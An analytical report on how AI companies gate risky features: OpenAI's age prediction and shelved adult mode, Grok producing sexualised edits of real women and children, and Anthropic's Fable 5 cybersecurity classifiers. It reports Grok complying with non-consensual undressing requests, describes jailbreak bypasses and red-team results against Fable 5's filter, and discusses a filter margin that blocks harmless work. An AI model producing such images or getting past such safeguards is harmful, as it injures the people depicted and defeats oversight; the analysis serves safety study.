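When OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, or has incomplete information, it defaults to what it calls "a safer experience". This provides a safety margin but also places some adults in the more conservative setting. Because the predictor is never completely certain about anyone, the size of that margin depends on how confident it must be before it treats a user as an adult. OpenAI hasn't published that threshold.

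An adult can leave the teen mode by verifying their age with Persona, an outside company, using a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. OpenAI then stops predicting that user's age. In January 2026 the company promised that wrongly restricted users would always have a quick way to remove the restrictions. It now says on its help page that verification isn't available to every account, although adults moved into the teen mode by an updated prediction can use it.

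A selfie doesn't show a date of birth, and according to the help page, OpenAI may receive an age prediction from Persona instead. An adult who appeals with a selfie therefore seems to go from one age classifier to another, and only the ID check replaces the estimate with a document.

### What a wrong guess costs

If the predictor misclassifies an adult as a minor, the adult loses access to some content and role play and has to give Persona a selfie or an ID to get it back. OpenAI emails the adult about this and prompts them to verify their age. A minor misclassified as an adult gets no such notice and has little reason to report the mistake.

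How much protection a minor loses when the age predictor takes them for an adult depends on how well the teen mode works. For *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October 2026, the child-safety group Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts before and after the mode's launch. ChatGPT refused every request for sexual or romantic role play, but it played along when a tester addressed it as a partner and asked whether it was cheating. Psychiatrists had judged that 201 of the mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named professional. ChatGPT gave one in 77% of its replies to those prompts before the launch and 74% after it.

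Testers also discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teen accounts, for up to an hour, and no parent's account received an alert. OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active (*ChatGPT’s teen safeguards failed to alert parents during suicide conversations, report finds*, 2026). Common Sense Media accepts that some accounts had been linked for less than the three hours OpenAI says alerts require, but says others had been linked longer. OpenAI's objection weakens the finding about alerts but doesn't explain the missing crisis resources.

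Even if the age predictor works perfectly, it places teenagers in a mode that has weaknesses. However, that mode did mostly block sexual content, which is what the adult mode would have allowed.

### The adult mode, announced and postponed

OpenAI first banned erotic content in late 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *OpenAI’s Bid to Allow X-rated Talk Is Freaking Out Its Own Advisers*. Executives had noticed that AI Dungeon, a text game built on the company's technology, sometimes steered players into scenes of violent sexual exploitation. OpenAI was willing to allow some erotica, but its moderation tools were not precise enough to separate it from scenes involving minors or a lack of consent, so the company banned the whole category.

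According to Futurism, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in October 2025 to introduce "erotica for verified adults" that December. When the investor Mark Cuban, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others criticised the plan, Altman replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Fortune (2025) reported that he compared the plan to R-rated films, which adults may watch while cinemas restrict children's access.

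The launch slipped to the first quarter of 2026. In January OpenAI discussed the plan with its council on well-being and AI, which Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* describes as a group of eight researchers and experts. The council unanimously opposed the plan, warning that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to use adult mode. Even a perfect age predictor would have addressed only the objection about minors. One member said OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", citing users who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with the chatbot.

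In early March OpenAI postponed the mode again and said it was prioritising other products. The Journal's sources also mentioned internal concerns and technical problems. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* reports that a spokesperson confirmed the mode was "on hold" with no timeline. OpenAI wanted long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding.

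Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), published in September, reported that the mode still had no launch date. OpenAI appears not to have launched it by December 2026.

The age predictor was only one of the reasons OpenAI halted adult mode. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that investors saw a poor balance of risk and reward, while employees questioned whether the project suited OpenAI's mission. The mode would also have needed a second filter to separate permitted erotica from forbidden kinds, which the company's tools had failed to do in 2021. OpenAI planned to avoid part of that difficulty by allowing only text and leaving erotic images, voice and video switched off.

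### Twelve percent of 100 million

The Journal's sources said the predictor was "at one point" classifying about 12% of minors as adults. The Journal didn't describe the test behind this figure, so it's unclear whose accounts OpenAI used or what threshold it chose. The Financial Times reported an error rate of over 10%. OpenAI replied that its system performed in line with the rest of the industry, and a spokeswoman told the Journal that age prediction would never be completely foolproof. OpenAI didn't dispute the error rate in either reply, as reported.

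The Journal also put ChatGPT's users under 18 at about 100 million a week. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, the predictor would take

$$0.12 \times 100{,}000{,}000 = 12{,}000{,}000$$

minors for adults. This is an upper bound on how many could reach erotic chats in a given week through that mistake. It isn't a forecast, because many of those minors would never ask for erotica. Altman had also promised the feature to *verified* adults, so a minor who fooled the predictor might still have had to pass an age check. If one in ten of the 12 million tried to use the adult mode and verification stopped nine in ten of those, 120,000 would get through. Both of those fractions are invented, and there is no public evidence for better ones.

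The bound depends on the accuracy of the two figures behind it. If the 100 million counts only the minors whom OpenAI recognises, the true total would be about 114 million, and the predictor would miss about 14 million. The bound also does not cover teenagers who borrow a parent's account.

Common Sense Media's test raises further doubt about the 12%. Over seven days, testers wrote as young teenagers in more than 160 chats, using several accounts that gave the user's age as 19. The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users* reports 982 prompts. The testers mentioned puberty, middle-school homework and needing lifts from their parents, and some said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies but never moved an account to the teen mode or asked for verification.

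The 982 prompts are much weaker evidence than 982 separate tests, because the predictor classifies accounts and the testers used only a few accounts. A week is also a short time for a system that relies on patterns of use. Still, an account whose owner claims to be 19 at registration and 13 in conversation is a good example of the uncertainty that is supposed to trigger the safer default.

If the predictor missed 12% of minors and its errors were independent, it would miss three minors' accounts in a row less than 0.2% of the time. One possible explanation is that the 12% is an average that includes minors who gave their real age and are easy to recognise. The miss rate would then be higher among minors who claim to be adults, who are the ones an adult mode would have to keep out.

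OpenAI hasn't published the corresponding error rate for adults either. Common Sense Media cites over a billion weekly users for September 2026, which would leave roughly 900 million adults. The table shows results for three invented adult error rates, assuming that the predictor recognises 88 million minors.

| Adults taken for minors | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of all restricted users |
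|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 million | about 9% |
| 5% | 45 million | about 34% |
| 10% | 90 million | about 51% |

OpenAI could reduce the 12% by restricting more of the accounts it is unsure about, but only a better classifier would reduce both errors at once. In November 2026, the company reported a similar improvement on a different task, detecting images of child sexual abuse. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*, the new classifier flagged 48% fewer images in early tests but found the same number of abusive ones.

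### The same error rate for two features

A predictor that misses 12% of minors can be good enough for the teen mode but not for an adult mode. Without a predictor, ChatGPT would have to rely on users' stated ages, so every minor who claimed to be an adult would get the adult version. Catching 88% of them would be a large improvement, and the other 12% would be no worse off.

ChatGPT is currently supposed to refuse requests for erotica from everyone. Compared with that ban, launching the adult mode would cause a new harm by exposing minors whom the age predictor mistakes for adults. In the teen mode, the minors it misses remain exposed to a harm that existed before the mode was introduced.

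If minors and adults are equally likely to want erotic chats, then with 900 million adults and 12 million missed minors, the mode would serve about 75 adults for each minor it exposed. Under the break-even rule from the earlier invented example, launching it would be worthwhile only if the harm of exposing one minor were less than the combined benefit to 75 adults. The ratio was far higher in that example because harmful requests were extremely rare, whereas about one in ten ChatGPT users is a minor.

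Verification would improve the ratio. If it stopped 99% of the minors the predictor missed and passed every adult, the mode would serve 7,500 adults for each minor exposed. But the two checks may fail on the same people, since a 17-year-old who seems adult in their conversations may also look adult in a selfie.

### Character.AI's ban

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, took a stricter course. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November, with a two-hour daily limit until then. Younger users could still make videos and stories with the characters. The mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, had sued the company, alleging that her son killed himself at the prompting of a chatbot he was in love with. The company also settled the lawsuit, according to the Hindustan Times.

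Character.AI disabled open-ended chat only for minors, so it had to identify which users were minors, a step that disabling chat for everyone would not have required. It introduced its own age model alongside outside tools, including Persona. A 15-year-old who claims to be 20 and passes those checks can chat as freely as before.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that Character.AI and OpenAI each recognise 88% of minors, and that OpenAI's teen mode removes 80% of the risk to those it covers. Character.AI's ban would leave 12% of the original risk, all of it borne by the missed minors. The teen mode would leave about 30%, because recognised minors would still face a fifth of their original risk. Neither company could bring the risk below 12% without recognising more minors.

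A ban also gives teenagers a stronger reason to lie about their age than a restricted mode does. If so many lied that Character.AI recognised only 70% of minors, the ban would leave 30% of the risk and lose its advantage. The ban would also be harder on misclassified adults, who would lose open-ended chat entirely until they proved their age.

A company can avoid depending on an age estimate only by treating all users alike. OpenAI does this by forbidding erotica for everyone. Anthropic did something similar when it suspended Claude Fable 5 for all users because it could not check their nationality, a case discussed later.

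### Privacy, adult users and child safety

People who value privacy can object to both approaches. To estimate ages, a company has to analyse how all its users behave, including adults, and users who appeal have to provide a selfie or ID. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI says it puts teen safety ahead of privacy and freedom when they conflict. It also says that Persona deletes selfies and IDs within seven days, that OpenAI never receives them, and that verified users are exempt from further prediction. The exemption is of limited help to users who don't want OpenAI to profile them, because they have to give another company their face or an identity document to get it.

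In *Teen Safety is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers*, J (2025), who advises companies on youth safety, questions whether safety and privacy have to conflict so sharply, and argues that this framing can obscure designs that serve both. She also observes that ChatGPT lacks the obstacles many other platforms have, such as card checks, so age prediction becomes the primary safeguard instead of a backup. If so, users give up some privacy for a protection whose error rate they can't see.

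Some OpenAI employees worried that blocking erotic chats followed the reasoning once used to ban LGBT content. *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) makes the opposite complaint, that OpenAI knows how to make its chatbot less harmful but gives the safer version only to teenagers. OpenAI answers both with its principle of treating adults like adults. This is a better reply to the employees than to Elgan, because adults can also become dependent on a chatbot.

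Child-safety groups doubt that the protections reach the children who need them. In *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, published when the teen mode launched, Torney and Radesky supported a separate experience for minors in principle but asked how well OpenAI could detect teenagers who were logged out or had given a false age. Two months later their organisation, Common Sense Media, called on OpenAI to keep under-18s off ChatGPT until it was safe for them.

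OpenAI would have trouble enforcing such a ban with a predictor that failed to recognise any of the testers' supposed 13-year-olds. A ban would still stop the company from marketing ChatGPT to minors and would exclude those who gave their true age. But some of those excluded would then claim to be adults and lose the protections they have now. California's Adam's Law, which Common Sense Media sponsored and OpenAI endorsed, will require age assurance from July 2027. That could make a ban easier to enforce, depending on how strict the required check is.

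For the adult mode alone, OpenAI could require an ID only from people who want erotica. Access would then depend on permission, as Saltzer and Schroeder recommended, and only people who chose the feature would give up any privacy. Some minors would still get in with a borrowed ID or account, but the predictor's 12% would matter much less. The council's warning about emotional dependence would still stand, since it applies even to people known to be adults.

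## Grok's image editing, restricted in steps

OpenAI could postpone its adult mode because nobody was using it yet, but xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, faced a similar decision about a feature that was already public. Users of X, Musk's social network, can ask xAI's chatbot, Grok, in a post to make or alter a picture, and Grok's account publishes the result as a reply. Grok also has its own app and website. In late December 2025 xAI made it easy to edit other people's photographs, and within days people were using Grok to undress women and children in them. xAI left the editing on and restricted it several times over the following month.

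### A new button and a surge of images

PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026), which draws on a later court judgment, dates Grok's image editing feature to about 29 December. The feature let users have Grok alter any image they found on X. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days.

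xAI's own rules already prohibited sexualising children, as Bloomberg's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) pointed out on 2 January. By the next day the Grok account had admitted to "lapses in safeguards" and promised urgent fixes, as Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, reported. TRT World quotes a further admission of "isolated cases" involving minors in minimal clothing. These statements came from the chatbot's account, so they are weak evidence of what xAI's engineers knew or had fixed.

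Two published estimates suggest the cases were widespread. Conger and her colleagues at the New York Times analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted in the first week of January. One AI model picked out the images that contained women, another judged whether those were sexual, and people checked a selection. At least 41% of the posts were sexualised images of women, which gives an estimated 1.8 million such images over the nine days.

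The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from 29 December to 8 January. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of them, or 65%, were sexualised. At that rate, 4.6 million images would include about 3 million sexualised ones. The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 in total, or more than 2,000 a day.

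CCDH's total is higher partly because it includes men and children and covers two more days. It also counts anyone in swimwear or underwear as sexualised. Neither estimate shows who had consented, so neither is a count of abusive edits. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as a minimum for images of children, but that figure is a central estimate. With 101 cases in the sample, sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. Both studies also leave out images people made privately in the app.

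These proportions matter for the choice between tightening a filter and disabling a capability. The service in the invented example at the start received 100,000 harmless requests for each harmful one, whereas on CCDH's figures Grok posted only about one other image for every two sexualised ones. A filter that blocked 5% of the 1.6 million other images and 90% of the 3 million sexualised ones would still have let through 300,000 sexualised images, or one for every five harmless images delivered. Even if only a tenth of the sexualised images harmed anyone, Grok would have produced about 14 harmless images for each harmful one. Switching off image generation on X for those days would therefore have blocked few harmless images for each harm it prevented.

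### What xAI changed in January

xAI chose to restrict the feature instead.

| Date | Change | Kind of response | What it left available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January | Reject requests for sexualised images of minors | Tightened a filter | Sexualised edits of adults |
| 8–9 January | Limit image-making through Grok on X to paying users | Narrowed access | The same functions for subscribers, and free use of the app |
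| 14 January | Stop the Grok account on X from editing real people into revealing clothing | Tightened a filter, for all users | Other edits of real people, and Grok outside X |
| 14 January | Block images of real people in bikinis or underwear where they are illegal | Tightened a filter, by country | The same images in other countries |
| 20 January | Strengthen safeguards against nudity and revealing edits | Tightened a filter | Editing itself |

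None of these steps disabled image editing for everyone, and xAI's announcements, as reported, included no error rate or test result for any of them. The company's lawyers described the changes of 4 and 20 January in a letter two months later.

xAI's reason for the paid limit, according to AP, was that people who abused the Grok account could then "be held accountable". Payment may help X identify an abuser after an image is public, and the prospect may deter some people. But it is a poor substitute for vetting, which is supposed to keep likely abusers out in advance. Subscribers still reached the same model behind the same filters. Conger and colleagues report that the limit significantly reduced the number of images, though that doesn't show whether the share that was abusive fell. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) noted that the separate Grok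 app still made images without a subscription.

*XAI blocks Grok from making sexualized images of real people after backlash*, by Wagner, describes the change of 14 January as "disabling the ability" to create such images. In practice it was another filter, because software had to decide which edits were revealing and which pictures showed real people. The change led Grok's account on X to ignore most requests for bikinis, but Conger and colleagues found that it still put women in other revealing or close-fitting clothes. They reported on 22 January that the restrictions did not extend to the app or website.

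The block by country requires a judgement about law as well as one about clothing. It depends on where the user is, but the person in the photograph may live in another country. A woman in a country that prohibits these images gains little if a user elsewhere can still make one of her.

Restricting new images also did not remove those already public. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

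### Tests after the restrictions

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, tested the Grok chatbot in two rounds. Reuters published *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* on 3 February 2026, and the Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the details. The reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. They told Grok that the people pictured had not consented. They did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts.

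| Dates | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 successful requests in the first round, the reporters had also warned that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said that the images would be used to degrade the person. These statements should have made the requests unusually easy to recognise for any filter that took them into account at all.

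The second round came after the changes of 20 January and after Reuters had asked xAI for comment. The lower share may reflect an improvement, but with so few requests the difference could also be due to chance. Grok called the request inappropriate in only seven of the 24 unsuccessful cases. In others it gave no answer, returned a generic error or generated an image of somebody else, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with a guardrail.

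Reuters tested the chatbot, whereas the announcement of 14 January concerned Grok's public account on X, which was no longer producing images in such large numbers. The results therefore show that users could get much the same capability elsewhere, not that the block on X failed. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama all declined identical or nearly identical requests, so rival companies' guardrails could detect them.

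Journalists and campaigners found other gaps in the restrictions. According to PPC Land, the Guardian reported on 16 January that it had used Grok to make short videos undressing real women and had posted them on X without apparent moderation. On 9 March Offlimits, a Dutch nonprofit that combats online sexual abuse, used Grok to make a sexualised video from one photograph of a real person, and Grok did not check for consent.

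By then xAI had been adding safeguards for two months, and people outside the company were still finding gaps. This is the main danger of patching a filter while the capability stays on. Each change addressed abuse that people had already reported but left a similar version available, such as different clothing, a different interface or video instead of a still image. Users could look for these gaps at any time, and each successful attempt harmed the person in the photograph. If xAI had paused editing until outside testers had tested every way of reaching it, the reporters' requests would have delayed its return instead of revealing a failure in public.

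### A Dutch court rejects xAI's assurances

Musk blamed users for abusing the technology, and xAI answered Reuters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies". In the Netherlands, where Offlimits had sued, xAI's lawyers categorically denied that Grok could still produce non-consensual intimate images of real people or child sexual abuse material.

The Amsterdam District Court ruled against xAI on 26 March. *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026) explains that the court compared this denial with the video Offlimits had made on the day it received the denial. One video provides almost no information about Grok's miss rate, but it is enough to cast doubt on a claim that such videos are impossible. The court also noted that xAI argued both that Grok could not generate child sexual abuse material and that nobody could guarantee this completely.

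xAI also admitted that it had not tested requests that specified an age under 18, because making such images would itself be illegal. Its filter of 4 January therefore protected children with a threshold that its own staff had not checked in the most obvious way. The legal obstacle is real, but it may be narrower than xAI suggested. A filter on requests reads the text before Grok draws anything, so engineers could disconnect the image generator and test the filter alone, if lawyers agreed that writing the requests was lawful. If no lawful test is possible, the company has a stronger reason to disable the function than to assume that the filter works.

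The court prohibited xAI from generating or distributing, without explicit consent, images that undress people living in the Netherlands, and from producing child sexual abuse material there. It rejected the argument that only the users were responsible. Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026) reports that the order also bars Grok from X for as long as xAI is in breach. Each of the three companies involved faces a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. xAI may thus keep the capability behind a filter, but X has to remove Grok altogether if the filter fails.

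The order also shows the weakness of blocking by country. The court's summary in Rechtbank Amsterdam's *Vonnis in kort geding van 26 maart 2026* (2026) limits the ban to images of people living in the Netherlands and to images made or distributed there. But Grok doesn't check where the people in photographs live, so Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI can no longer offer the undressing function anywhere. This is the claimant's reading of an urgent, provisional ruling, but it is hard to see how else xAI could comply without establishing where every person in an uploaded photograph lives.

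### Investigations still open at the end of 2026

Malaysia and Indonesia blocked access to Grok in January, which disabled all of it for people there, including features unrelated to images. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced another on 26 January, into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service. Ireland's data protection regulator opened one in February.

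The Commission's case was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle wrote about it. She found that X had not assessed Grok in any of its three annual risk reports, and had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a low risk in one of them. She also cited internal documents indicating that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. If so, the team was very small for testing image editing for tens of millions of users.

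By 14 October, the UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, had finished gathering evidence and was deciding whether X had broken the law, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Ofcom cannot investigate how the standalone Grok service creates illegal images because of gaps in the law's coverage of chatbots. Ofcom says that xAI, since renamed SpaceXAI, nevertheless blocked images of real people in revealing clothing on that service after the regulator intervened in January.

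That is hard to reconcile with the New York Times, which reported no such restriction on the app or website, and with Reuters, whose reporters obtained 29 images from the chatbot at the end of the month. The block may have come later, or it may have been in place and missed most of the requests. A regulator's statement that a company has introduced a restriction doesn't show how often the restriction works.

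The EU has also changed its AI Act, which since 2 December 2026 has banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. But Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that companies may sell a system that has adequate technical safeguards against such images. In effect, the ban requires general image editors to have an adequate filter, and regulators will have to decide how a company proves that its filter is adequate. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

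### Martin Luther King Jr. in Sora

OpenAI had made a narrower decision in October 2025, when it paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video generator, Sora, but kept the rest of Sora running. Users had made disrespectful videos of King. In a joint statement with his estate, OpenAI said it had paused the depictions at the estate's request while it strengthened its guardrails for historical figures.

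This pause still needed a filter to recognise requests for King or his face in a finished video, but the filtering was much easier than Grok's. King has one name with a few variants, and there are plenty of photographs of him. His estate had settled the question of consent for every possible video. The pause covered respectful depictions too, so OpenAI didn't need to decide which ones were disrespectful. This blocked harmless uses, such as a history lesson, but made the rule simple to apply.

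Such a rule is also easy to check. Testers can ask for King in several hundred ways and count any recognisable result as a miss, without breaking the law or humiliating anyone. OpenAI's statement included no error rate, but anyone with access to Sora could have estimated one.

xAI's rule of 14 January required it to recognise both that a picture showed a real person and that the edited clothing would be revealing. If a filter got each judgement right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would catch about 90% of the prohibited edits. Reasonable people disagree about which clothes are revealing, so the second judgement has no exact right answer. xAI prohibited these edits even when the person shown had agreed to them, so it did not have to judge consent, which no classifier can detect in a photograph. The Dutch order permits edits with explicit consent, but a company that uses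 this exception must obtain and verify that consent.

A list of protected people would not have solved xAI's problem, because the women whose pictures Grok altered included ordinary users of X as well as celebrities. To list those users, X would have needed to identify them and keep a reference image of each face, and many would have learned they needed protection only after somebody posted an altered picture.

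### Switching off edits of people

xAI could have drawn a wider boundary and disabled all editing of photographs that show people. The filter would then need to answer only whether a photograph contains a person, which is usually a matter of fact. Engineers can test that lawfully on ordinary pictures, and they can easily collect the 30,000 or so that they would need to support a miss rate below one in 10,000, at least for users who aren't trying to fool the detector.

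People edit photographs of people all the time, so a permanent rule would block many ordinary edits, such as brightening a family portrait or removing a stranger from a holiday picture. The detector would also block some photographs of statues and posters. Since rival chatbots refused Reuters' requests, such a broad ban was probably unnecessary in the long run.

Disabling the capability looks workable as a temporary measure in January 2026. The editing button was only days old, so few people could have come to depend on it. xAI could also have avoided the detector by switching off editing for all uploaded images. It had already removed the function for non-paying users on X within two weeks of its launch, and nothing in the published record suggests that it couldn't have done the same for subscribers. The switch would have had to cover the app, the website and video, where later tests found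 gaps.

Disabling the editing of uploaded photographs would have protected private people, because a model usually can't draw them from a name alone and somebody has to upload a photograph first. It would not have stopped people from requesting sexualised pictures of celebrities by name, since an image model may have learned their faces in training. A list of blocked names like the one OpenAI began with King would help with those requests, but it would leave out private people.

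## Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity filter

xAI released its editing feature first and restricted it after people had abused it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did the reverse with Claude Fable 5. It released the model on 9 June 2026 behind filters that it had deliberately set to catch some harmless requests, and planned to loosen them later. Three days later, a US government order led it to switch the model off for everyone. Fable 5 came back on 1 July with a stricter filter, so within a month Anthropic had used a conservative setting, disabled the model and tightened the filter.

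### One model under two names

Anthropic sells one model as two products. Claude Fable 5 is for the public and has filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the use of a model's answers to train a competing one. Claude Mythos 5 lacks the cybersecurity filter. Anthropic at first offered it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its program for organisations that defend critical software. In April, Anthropic had limited an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to the same kind of partner and said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse.

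When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's apps send it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tell the user. According to Anthropic (2026), when developers connect their own software to Fable 5, a flagged request fails by default with a stated reason, and they have to set up the fallback themselves.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two products reports the company's safety tests and shows how much capability the fallback removes. The Mythos 5 scores are for the model with its safeguards off.

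| Test | What the score measures | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Known vulnerabilities reproduced from a description | 83.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Programs made to crash, or worse, without hints | 80.0% | 61.5% |
| ExploitBench | Steps towards a full exploit completed | 78% | 40% |
| Firefox 147 | Attempts that produced a working exploit | 88.4% | 8.8% |

The two models are fairly close at reproducing a weakness described to them but much further apart at turning one into a working attack, and the filter mainly withholds that extra ability. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests it receives. That claim is too strong, because Opus 4.8 still produced a working Firefox exploit in about one attempt in 11. When the filter blocks an attacker, the fallback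 limits them to what Opus 4.8 can do with its own safeguards in place.

### How the filter works

The filter has two stages. A *probe*, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and sends anything suspicious to a second classifier, which is a language model. The second classifier combines the probe's output with its own assessment of the conversation to decide whether to block. Running the expensive classifier on only a fraction of the traffic saves money, but a harmful conversation that the probe misses never reaches it.

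Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of prohibited conversations, on versions of them altered to imitate attempts to get past safeguards, and on attacks generated by its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts through tools, because those would allow large-scale abuse.

On ExploitBench, the filter flagged 407 of 410 runs. If the runs were independent, the miss rate would be below about 1.9% with 95% confidence. But they covered only 41 vulnerabilities, with ten runs each, so they provide less information than 410 separate attacks would. The filter also took an average of 27 turns to act, and the model may have done part of the work by then. Real attackers would try to evade the safeguards, but according to Anthropic, nobody did so in its launch evaluations of cyber tasks.

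### A margin of harmless requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a request has to look very clearly safe to pass the company's cybersecurity classifiers. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch because the underlying model was unusually useful to attackers and the company wanted to give everyone the model's other abilities soon. The system card states more directly that Anthropic prioritized the classifiers' coverage over their precision to launch sooner.

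In early July Anthropic described the four categories of use that the classifiers are supposed to tell apart:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, malware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, escaping from a virtual machine | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
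| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can find, scanning public systems | Allow many, block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Secure coding, debugging, analysing logs | Allow, with some blocks by mistake |

The margin is also meant to limit the damage from a *bypass* (often called a jailbreak), a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores harm from 0 to 1 and that seriously harmful requests score 0.8 or more. With the threshold at 0.8, a trick that lowers a request's score by 0.1 lets some seriously harmful requests through. With the threshold at 0.5, the same trick lets through only requests that scored between 0.5 and 0.6, which are probably harmless. Anthropic calls such a bypass minor. An attacker would need to lower the score by more than 0.3 to get a seriously harmful request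 through.

The margin works only if bypasses change scores by small amounts. Ray's results suggest that some change them more, since a false claim of an administrator's approval misled most of the judges. Anthropic recognises two worse cases, a narrow bypass that reaches one specific harmful behaviour and a universal bypass that opens a whole class of them. A margin offers little protection against a universal bypass. As with Ray's stricter calibration limit, nobody knows how wide the margin has to be, and Anthropic's account doesn't state how wide it is.

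The definition of the dual-use categories also makes them hard to apply. In July, Anthropic wanted to block the discovery of vulnerabilities that other widely available models couldn't find and allow the discovery of the rest. A request to check code for weaknesses doesn't show which kind the code contains. The answer sometimes gives the classifier more information, but applying the definition would still require knowing what every rival model could have found, which changes with each release.

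### Who pays for the margin

At launch, Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers all of the model's filters and doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones. If one session in 1,000 were malicious and the filters caught it, a 5% trigger rate would mean 49 harmless sessions flagged for each malicious one. The average also doesn't show which users are affected, and somebody who tests networks for a living could trigger the cybersecurity filter every day even if a novelist never does.

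Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management, accepted that the safeguards would block some benign requests at first (Fortune, 2026). Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

The system card also reports that Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects when tested without the app's standing instructions. The prompts came from 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy. Model switching was active during the test, so a prompt that went to Opus 4.8 and got an answer presumably didn't count as a refusal. A security engineer can learn almost nothing from this test about how often Fable 5 itself will answer.

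In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi defends the design by arguing that Anthropic was never going to give everyone Mythos 5, so the practical alternative to sending users to Opus 4.8 in 5% of sessions was giving them Opus 4.8 in all of them. This seems right as an argument against withholding Fable 5. A security engineer whom the filter always sends to Opus 4.8 is roughly where they were before the launch, and most other users are better off. The argument gives less support for making the margin as wide as it was, and Zvi himself wants Anthropic to reduce the 5% to 1% and then 0.1%.

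### What testers could break before launch

Anthropic expected that the filter could be broken. In the system card, the company predicts that the classifiers will withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promises a quick update if a universal bypass becomes public.

Several groups found evidence that the filter is strong. In a public contest that rewarded successful attacks, people made about 100,000 attempts, equivalent to around 1,000 hours of work. They found no universal bypass and only two that worked on a specific task. That contest used Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's. A smaller private contest used Fable 5 itself, and none of its 2,000 submissions succeeded. Another tester tried harmful single requests with 30 publicly known bypass techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

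The UK's AI Security Institute did better in much less time. Within a few hours, its testers found a method that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They extended it to tasks with several steps in about two more days, but it worked only some of the time and couldn't reliably complete long tasks. The company Trajectory Labs spent five days adapting a method that used Opus 4.8, with safeguards similar to Fable 5's, to exploit a Firefox vulnerability.

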